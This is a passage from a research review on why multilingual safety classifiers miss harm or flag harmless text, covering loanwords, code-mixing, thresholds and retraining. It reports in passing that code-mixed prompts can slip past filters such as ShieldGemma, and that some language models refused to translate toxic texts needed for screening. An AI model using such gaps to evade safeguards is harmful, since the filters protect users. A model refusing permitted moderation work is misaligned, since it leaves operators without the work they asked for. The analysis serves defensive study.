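| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared pieces, the models transferred almost nothing from English in most languages. Even shared pieces with dissimilar meanings helped a lot. Zhou and colleagues' models had no shared vocabulary and still organised meanings in much the same way, which seems to conflict with this result, but the researchers had to supply the rotation that lined the models up. An ordinary multilingual model has to line up its languages by itself during training, and shared words may make this possible.

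Turkish is the only language in which sharing all pieces did clearly worse than sharing only those with similar meanings. Interference from pieces with dissimilar meanings could be part of the reason, but not all of it, because sharing only those pieces also did better than sharing all pieces.

Kallini and colleagues also compared embeddings in layer 6 of 12. When the languages shared all their common pieces, pieces with similar meanings ended up closer together than those with different meanings, and the gap grew during training. This suggests the models had learned to separate at least some senses. When the languages shared only the pieces with different meanings, those pieces ended up closer together in Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili than pieces with the same meaning, because they shared an entry. In Spanish and German, the two groups were about equally close. Kallini and colleagues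 suggest that context in more distant languages provides less information to correct the false match.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment can support. The paper's "false friends" are the half of the shared pieces that another model rated least similar in meaning, and they include many fragments and common short words. The scores are also averages over whole tests, and few of the questions in them are likely to depend on a misleading word. A model could therefore gain 15 points overall from shared vocabulary and still misread *brand* whenever it occurs.

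### Anchors and wrong senses

The two effects of shared entries are compatible. Shared words can link two languages so that most of what a model learns in English carries over, while a minority of those words bring in a meaning that does not fit. The best evidence for the benefit is Kallini and colleagues' task scores, and the best evidence for the harm is the embeddings of false friends in layers 5 and 12 of the Dutch-English models and layer 6 of the models for more distant language pairs.

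All of these models were roughly the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and most were trained on far less text than a current chatbot. Larger models probably separate senses better, though they still make mistakes on benchmarks of false friends.

Neither study tested whether shared words also help safety training carry over. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It examined how well training data in one language supports hate-speech detection in another, across 14 languages. Linguistic similarity predicted success better than the other factors measured. Related languages share grammar as well as many words, and Zhou and colleagues found that similarity in grammar predicted how well their models aligned even though those models had no words in common. Shared vocabulary may therefore contribute little to this result.

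In Nozza's experiment with hate-speech classifiers, the classifier trained on Spanish did worse on Italian misogyny than the one trained on English, even though Spanish is much closer to Italian and Spanish *puta* resembles Italian *puttana* in both form and meaning. Removing the taboo expressions shrank the gap between the two classifiers' scores from 0.112 to 0.035. We would expect this if the resemblance had made the Spanish-trained classifier more confident in the wrong sense of the word. But the Spanish and English datasets differed in other ways, and nobody measured the words' embeddings.

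The layer at which a wrong sense appears may determine whether it affects a safety decision. Leino and Tiedemann found that the languages overlapped most in the middle layers, while neurons specific to one language were concentrated in the first and last few layers. Balani and Panda found that one Qwen model separated harmful English requests from obviously harmless ones best at layer 13 of 28, but from harmless requests worded like harmful ones best at layer 23. If difficult distinctions emerge that late, a model has many layers in which to correct a misread word. The Dutch-English models had not corrected such words even in their last layer, but they were small and had no safety training.

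### From embedding to safety decision

None of these measurements shows that a misplaced embedding changes a safety decision. The rest of the sentence might determine the label anyway, and Aziz and colleagues found that models can answer requests even when they represent them as harmful.

In one kind of filter, the embedding does determine the decision. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored the embeddings of 13,811 harmful English prompts. The filter computes an embedding for each new prompt, *x*, in any language and compares it with all of them:

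s(x) = the highest cosine similarity between x and any stored prompt

With one threshold for all languages, the filter blocks a prompt if *s(x)* is at least 0.66. If a misread word lowered a harmful prompt's score from 0.68 to 0.64, the filter would let it through.

The researchers machine-translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On a set of standard attacks, the filter's AUC was 0.99 in English and between 0.85 and 0.88 in translation. On the most varied set, it was about 0.6 in every language, including English, so translation was not the main problem there. With false alarms limited to 1%, the filter caught only 3% to 6% of the harmful prompts in that set.

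Of these studies, this one comes closest to connecting embeddings with safety decisions, but it does not isolate the effect of individual words. The filter uses one embedding for a whole prompt, and a single word may barely change that embedding. Alanova and colleagues also did not test loanwords or false friends.

Researchers could use the Dutch-English design to run the missing test. They would train two classifiers on the same English safety data, identical except that loanwords with changed meanings have one entry for both languages in the first and a separate entry for each language in the second. If only the first flagged harmless Dutch sentences containing those words, the shared entries would be the cause. The researchers would also need to check that the second still caught harmful Dutch sentences, because it might raise fewer false alarms simply by having learned less about Dutch.

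To test an existing classifier, a tester could intervene directly, as Zhou and colleagues did with the capital cities. The tester would take a harmless German sentence that the classifier flags and replace the embedding of *Shitstorm* with that of *Empörungswelle*. This is the word swap described earlier, applied to embeddings instead of text. Repeating it at each layer would show where the wrong sense affects the label, if it does. This test would also need the control with *Meeting* and *Besprechung*.

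## Whether systems miss harm or flag harmless text, and what retraining changes

Each of the four explanations predicts a particular pattern of errors, and each also predicts which kind of new training should reduce them:

| Explanation | Errors it predicts | Training that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word meanings | False alarms on words that became milder, misses on words that became more dangerous | Texts that use the words in their local senses |
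| Thin safety training | Mostly misses, whichever words people use | Safety examples in the language or mixture |
| Unfamiliar spelling and script | Errors of either kind, depending on the written form | The same texts in the missing written forms |
| Shared refusal | Failures tied to one model or one request | Safety examples in a few languages |

One batch of new data often does several of these jobs at once, so a successful cure rarely points to a single cause.

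### The same texts in English and mixed with Tamil

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, measured how mixing languages changes what a moderation system does. They took English texts that people had labelled as hateful or not, and used an automatic pipeline to make a Tamil-English version and a Tamil version of each. They then trained multilingual BERT to detect hate on English texts only. The system could make three decisions based on the model's score, *s*:

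allow if s < 0.031; flag if s > 0.80; otherwise send to human review

The researchers chose these thresholds on 738 English texts. They wanted as few reviews as possible while allowing at most 5% of hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They kept the thresholds fixed for the main test, which had 3,017 texts in all three versions:

| Version | Hateful texts allowed | Harmless texts flagged | All texts sent to review |
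|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil-English | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The decision changed for 26.5% of the texts when they were in Tamil-English instead of English, and for 55.7% when they were in Tamil.

Misses fell largely because the system sent more hateful texts to human review, which doesn't show that the model became better at recognising hate. The system allows a text only if the model's estimated probability of hate is below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and mixed texts fell below it less often. Of the hateful texts that the system had allowed in English, 79.3% went to review in the mixed version and 12.1% were flagged. Without human reviewers, the system would have had to classify the reviewed texts itself, and the published figures don't show how many it would have got wrong.

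By a rough calculation, about four fifths of the new false alarms came from borderline texts, those whose English versions the system had sent to review. The system flagged 28.3% of the harmless mixed texts in this group, but only 1.5% of those whose English versions it had allowed.

Two published examples suggest how such errors arise without any change of meaning. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged a version that kept all the important English words and added Tamil *oru* ("a"). An English sentence denying that there is anything bad about being a Muslim went to review, but the system flagged the mixed version, which kept *Muslim*, used the English word *problem*, and expressed the negation with Tamil *illa*.

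The second example complicates the prediction that thin training mainly causes misses, because the words the model cannot interpret may be reassuring rather than alarming. Suppose the toy classifier gives *Muslim* a weight of +2 because it learned from hate speech, *problem* +1.5 and a negation −1.5. With the baseline of −3, *z* is −1 and the score is 0.27. If the classifier has no weight for the Tamil negation, *z* rises to 0.5 and the score to 0.62, above a flagging threshold of 0.5. False alarms on mixed text are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that words have changed meaning.

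The size of the effect also depended on the model. MetaHateBERT, used without further training, flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts in English and 43.6% in the mixed version. HateBERT sent every text to review in both versions.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no retraining. The system screens both the English and the mixed version of a text and sends it to review if the two decisions differ. On mixed text, this reduced misses to 0.3% and false alarms to 4.6%, but raised the share of texts sent to review to 35.5%, or about 1,070 of 3,017. Without the rule, roughly 900 mixed texts and 420 English ones went to review. A simpler rule, which sends a text to review whenever the model's confidence is below 0.965, lowered false alarms to 3.2% but sent about 1,260 texts to review.

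A real user would supply only the mixed version, so an operator would need to have it translated into English. The researchers instead used the original English text, which is better than most translations would be. They also removed about a quarter of the generated texts as faulty, so their mixed texts may be tidier than real posts. Comparing two versions can catch an unstable decision whatever caused it, so the rule's success does not help decide among the four explanations.

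### Decisions that change in both directions

Results from *Going PLACES*, the study of prompts for image generators, seem to point the other way, because Google's ShieldGemma passed some code-mixed prompts that it flagged in English translation. The study concludes that mixing languages can get prompts past safety filters. But some decisions also changed in the opposite direction, as they did with Perspective API, another Google filter:

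| Filter | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | Flagged in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.13% | 1.57% | 3.33% |
| Perspective API | 5.27% | 4.97% | 15.66% |

The filters were inconsistent, but only slightly more lenient towards mixed text than towards English. Perspective API flagged 20.9% of the prompts in English and 20.6% in the mixed version, though about a quarter of the prompts it flagged in each version went unflagged in the other. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% in English and 4.9% in the mixed version.

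It is also unclear which of the two decisions was right. Participants submitted each prompt because an image generator had turned it into a harmful picture, but the organisers had encouraged them to write prompts that looked harmless. A filter that passes such a prompt may therefore have classified the text correctly.

In one published example, ShieldGemma or Perspective API passed a prompt about a man serving raw pork in a *masjid* but flagged it when "mosque" replaced that word. Hindi and Urdu speakers borrowed *masjid* from Arabic, and English "mosque" goes back to the same Arabic word. Both still mean the same thing, so a changed meaning cannot explain the different decisions. In the training data of a mainly English filter, "mosque" may appear more often in abusive texts. In the reverse example, a prompt about a man holding *igiya*, Hausa for "rope", was flagged only in Hausa, so an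 unfamiliar word can evidently raise a score as well as lower it.

### Confused replies that count as safe

Tests of chatbots can also hide misses by counting confused replies as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer project that sent harmful prompts to Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model. The team generated the prompts from recent news, mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. Scoring each reply as either safe or harmful would have rated 96% of them safe, but only 66% were real refusals. In about 30%, the model answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as something to translate, or produced incoherent text.

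By these figures, about 4% of the replies are harmful. If a later version of the model understood every prompt, that share could be anywhere from 4% to 34%. It would be about 6% if the newly understood prompts led to harmful replies at the same rate as the ones the model understands now. Nobody can tell from the safe-or-harmful score where in that range the share is likely to fall.

The same problem affects tests of retraining. Retraining that helps a chatbot understand mixed text might make the model appear less safe by turning confused replies into harmful ones, while retraining that damages comprehension might make it appear safer. After the team trained the model further on harmful English data, the share of confused replies rose to 44% or 45%. The exact shares are uncertain because Cohere Labs does not report how many prompts the team used, and a language model sorted the replies. The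 pattern agrees with the off-target replies that Akinode and colleagues found in African languages.

### When non-Latin script became a warning sign

New training data can also introduce errors. A classifier learns to associate harm with anything that is more common in its harmful examples than in its harmless ones. In a simple classifier like the toy model, the weight of a feature is roughly:

weight = ln(share of harmful texts with the feature ÷ share of harmless texts with the feature)

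Suppose a developer translates many harmful examples into Chinese but almost no harmless ones, so that 40% of the harmful texts and 1% of the harmless ones are in Chinese script. The script then gets a weight of ln(40), or about 3.7, where ln is the natural logarithm. A Chinese sentence with no alarming words has a *z* of 0.7 and a score of 0.67, so the classifier flags it. If 40% of the harmless texts are also in Chinese script, the weight is ln(1), or 0, and the sentence's score falls to 0.05.

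*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a case of this mistake. The developers' prompt classifier missed many harmful prompts when they were translated, so the developers translated their harmful examples. The resulting classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

To fix this, they translated harmless examples too. They paired each kind of harmful request with harmless ones that kept the topic and the alarming words but changed the purpose. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with one about investigating fires. They then translated both kinds of request into up to 46 languages. Harmful texts make up only 25% to 36% of the final data in each non-English language group, but both kinds of text are now common in every group.

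The report gives these error rates for the two versions of the classifier, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters:

| Language group | False alarms (0.8B) | Misses (0.8B) | False alarms (4B) | Misses (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
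| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The developers say the fix is only partial. They compare the smaller version's results with an English false-alarm rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different set of tests, and conclude that every other group does much worse. The English row in the same table is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the classifier no longer flags text for being in Chinese or Arabic script, and the problem remains only in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups.

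The Indic and Southeast Asian groups may each consist of one language. The table's overall averages match the results for PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If the table's figures come from that benchmark, the classifier flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai, and its results for Tamil and Indonesian are unknown.

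The developers attribute the two poor results to a shortage of harmful examples in these languages. Their own figures contradict this, because harmful texts make up a larger share of the Indic data (28.7%) and the Southeast Asian data (30.1%) than of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%). The quality of the translations or the way the model splits Hindi and Thai words could be responsible, but the developers tested neither. They also published no error rates from before the change, so the only evidence that balancing the data fixed the problem is their description and the sentence about the weather.

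### What balanced data teaches about words

The formula for weights applies to words as well as scripts. Suppose *Shitstorm* occurs in 2% of a classifier's harmful texts and 0.05% of its harmless ones. Its weight is again ln(40), and a harmless German sentence containing it scores 0.67. If the developer adds harmless German posts and the word then occurs in 1% of the harmless texts, its weight falls to ln(2), or about 0.7, and the sentence scores 0.09. The new posts teach the classifier that the word is often harmless in German, even if the developer only wanted to balance German against English.

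Even if retraining on balanced data fixes the errors, changed meanings may still have caused them. To test whether the fix depends on examples of the loanwords or only on German data in general, a developer could train two classifiers on the same balanced German data, but in one set replace every sentence that contains a loanword whose meaning has changed. If only the classifier trained without those loanwords still flagged them in harmless sentences, the fix would have depended on examples of their German meanings. If neither classifier flagged them, the other German data would have been enough.

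HaloGuard's data would be a weak source of local senses because it consists of translations from English. The developers gave their translators guidance on loanwords for each language but did not test whether it helped. A translated dataset contains *Shitstorm* only if a translator chooses the word, and it is unlikely to contain anything like a Japanese advertisement for "delivery health", which has no English original. Each text is also in a single language, so mixtures such as Hindi-English are only partly covered, as *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges.

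### From 13 languages to 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, asked how far safety training carries over to other languages without further training. They sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similar their XLM-R embeddings were, and chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into those languages and trained two versions of XLM-R on the translations.

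The larger version had an average F1 of 86.3 out of 100 in English. In 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety training, it scored between 82.6 and 86.3. Training in the target language hardly helped. In Assamese, a classifier trained only on Assamese scored 84.7, and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one.

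Like the results of Neuwinger and colleagues, this is good evidence that safety training transfers between languages. It is much weaker evidence about borrowed words, because the Assamese training data and tests were both translated from English. The training was therefore unlikely to teach the model local senses, and the tests were unlikely to measure whether it had learned them.

On the multilingual mixtures that Yoo and colleagues created, the two versions had F1 scores of 93.2 and 92.5. Those requests are all harmful, so the score reflects only misses:

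share of harmful requests caught = F1 ÷ (2 − F1), with F1 between 0 and 1

By this formula, the two versions missed about 13% and 14% of the mixed requests, while Llama Guard 3 missed about 38% and another small classifier, DuoGuard, about 64%. These rates don't account for harmless text flagged by mistake, so a classifier that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

The classifiers did worse on tests that include harmless text. XSTest combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. On a multilingual form of this test, the smaller version scored 67.0 and the larger one 69.8. The original English test has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score about 61.5. If the multilingual form has a similar balance, the classifiers did only slightly better than they would have by flagging everything.

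Bansal and Mishra also tested the classifiers on two untranslated datasets that reflect local culture. The classifiers scored 80.5 and 81.8 on IndicSafe, but only 69.4 and 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope. The researchers take the lower scores as a sign of how much their method depends on translated data. Changed word meanings could explain part of the difference, but so could unfamiliar customs or different ideas of what is harmful.

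### Translating the text before screening it

Instead of retraining a classifier, an operator can translate each text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared the two approaches on human-written toxic and harmless texts in 17 languages. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the available classifiers had been trained on a different kind of text from the test, but in only three of seven when a classifier had been trained on the same kind.

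The first result slightly favours translation because it compares the best combination of translator and classifier with the best classifier alone, and there were more combinations to choose from. When both approaches used the same multilingual classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was larger for languages with more text online and better translations, so the method helps least in languages with the least safety training. Some general-purpose language models also refused to translate toxic texts. Training one of them for translation reduced the refusals but made the screening less accurate for some low-resource languages.

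The study did not test loanwords, but translation could either remove a change of meaning or create an error from it. The outcome depends on whether the translator follows the word's meaning or its form:

| Original word | Translated by meaning | Translated by form | Likely error if translated by form |
|---|---|---|---|
| German *Shitstorm* | outcry | shitstorm | False alarm |
| Japanese *deriheru* | escort service | delivery health | Miss |
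| Japanese *kanningu* | cheating | cunning | Miss, if the operator forbids help with cheating |

A translator that translates a borrowed word by its meaning resolves the problem before the classifier receives the text, but one that goes by the word's form may create a new problem. *Kanningu* in Japanese script looks nothing like "cunning", for example, but a careless translation would put the English word into the text. Even a correct translation may be milder or harsher than the source, and a classifier cannot recover the original tone.

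Translation changes a text's language, spelling, script and individual words all at once, so any of the explanations could account for its success. In the four languages where a specially trained classifier did better, the original texts must have contained something useful that translation lost or that the English classifier had never learned. The advantage may have come from the local use of words or from the labelling rules of that particular dataset.

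### Training on Singapore's own vocabulary

The most developed attempt to teach a classifier local words comes from Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) collected 138,000 comments from local forums, used three language models to label them, and trained a classifier that outperformed general filters by 14% at separating safe from unsafe comments.

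In one of Foo and Khoo's examples, an English name acquired an offensive meaning. CECA is a trade agreement between Singapore and India, but on local forums "ceca" is also a slur for Indian nationals. A filter that treats the word only as the agreement's name would probably miss the slur, and one that flagged the word everywhere would remove news reports about trade. Changed meanings should cause misses like this, but Foo and Khoo did not report how often filters missed the word.

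In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that Singapore's government now uses. They kept an OpenAI embedding model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. The classifier's average F1 was 45.3 when trained on public English datasets alone, 80.3 when trained on local comments alone, and 81.5 when trained on both.

The researchers also trained Llama Guard 3 on Singlish comments, which raised its score on a Singlish test from 55.2 to 89.8. Singlish uses Latin letters, so an unfamiliar script cannot explain the gain. Irregular spelling might explain part of it. When the researchers added random spelling mistakes to the test and altered its capitals and punctuation, the score of OpenAI's moderation filter fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while LionGuard 2 lost only 1.5 points.

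Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Lost in Localization*) built the test, RabakBench, from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Several features of RabakBench exaggerate the value of local vocabulary. The same three language models labelled RabakBench and LionGuard 2's training data, so a classifier trained on that data had also learned the benchmark's labelling rules. The researchers generated about a fifth of the Singlish texts specifically to make existing filters, including Llama Guard 3, fail. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) also criticises RabakBench because its texts come from online forums and mostly resemble conversations between people, not requests to a chatbot.

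The F1 scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged every text would score about 86.8, only slightly below LionGuard 2's 88.1 in Singlish. A low score must therefore come mainly from missed unsafe texts. By a rough calculation, Llama Guard 3 missed about three fifths of the unsafe Singlish texts before its extra training.

Chua and colleagues nevertheless emphasise a false alarm. People in Singapore talk about jumping onto the tracks of the MRT, the city's metro, to express frustration, and most of the filters flagged the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. Each word keeps its usual English meaning, but the phrase, like the Italian exclamations, is alarming only if a reader takes it literally. The researchers did not count how many errors such expressions caused.

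Because the texts have the same content in all four languages, RabakBench can help show whether Singlish vocabulary was the main obstacle. These are the F1 scores of some of the filters:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

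Translating the Singlish texts into ordinary Chinese, Malay or Tamil clearly hurt the performance of WildGuard, which was trained on English, and slightly hurt that of Llama Guard 3. Translation should have helped if local words were the main difficulty, so poor coverage of the other languages more likely explains these two results. Qwen3Guard did 3 to 5 points better on the translations than on the Singlish originals, which is consistent with local vocabulary causing a small share of its errors, though the translations may also have stated the harm more plainly. Its fairly even results also suggest that a filter can do well on these texts without special training on Singapore's vocabulary.

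Local knowledge also carried over between languages. LionGuard 2's training data contained no texts wholly in Chinese or Malay, yet it scored 87.8 in one and 78.4 in the other (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language). It scored lower in Tamil, at 66.6.

Tan and colleagues' classifier scored 50.9 on the Tamil part of RabakBench when it was trained only on Singlish comments. They tried to improve this result by adding machine translations of the comments into Malay and Tamil, but the score fell to 23.1. They suspect that the machine translation had removed some of the toxicity or got the context wrong. When Chua and colleagues built RabakBench, they also found that standard translation systems often softened toxic texts or mistranslated local slang. Translated data worked much better for Bansal and Mishra, but they started from ordinary English and mostly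 tested on translated text as well. Slang-filled forum comments are harder to translate, and they are also where borrowed words with new meanings are most likely to appear.
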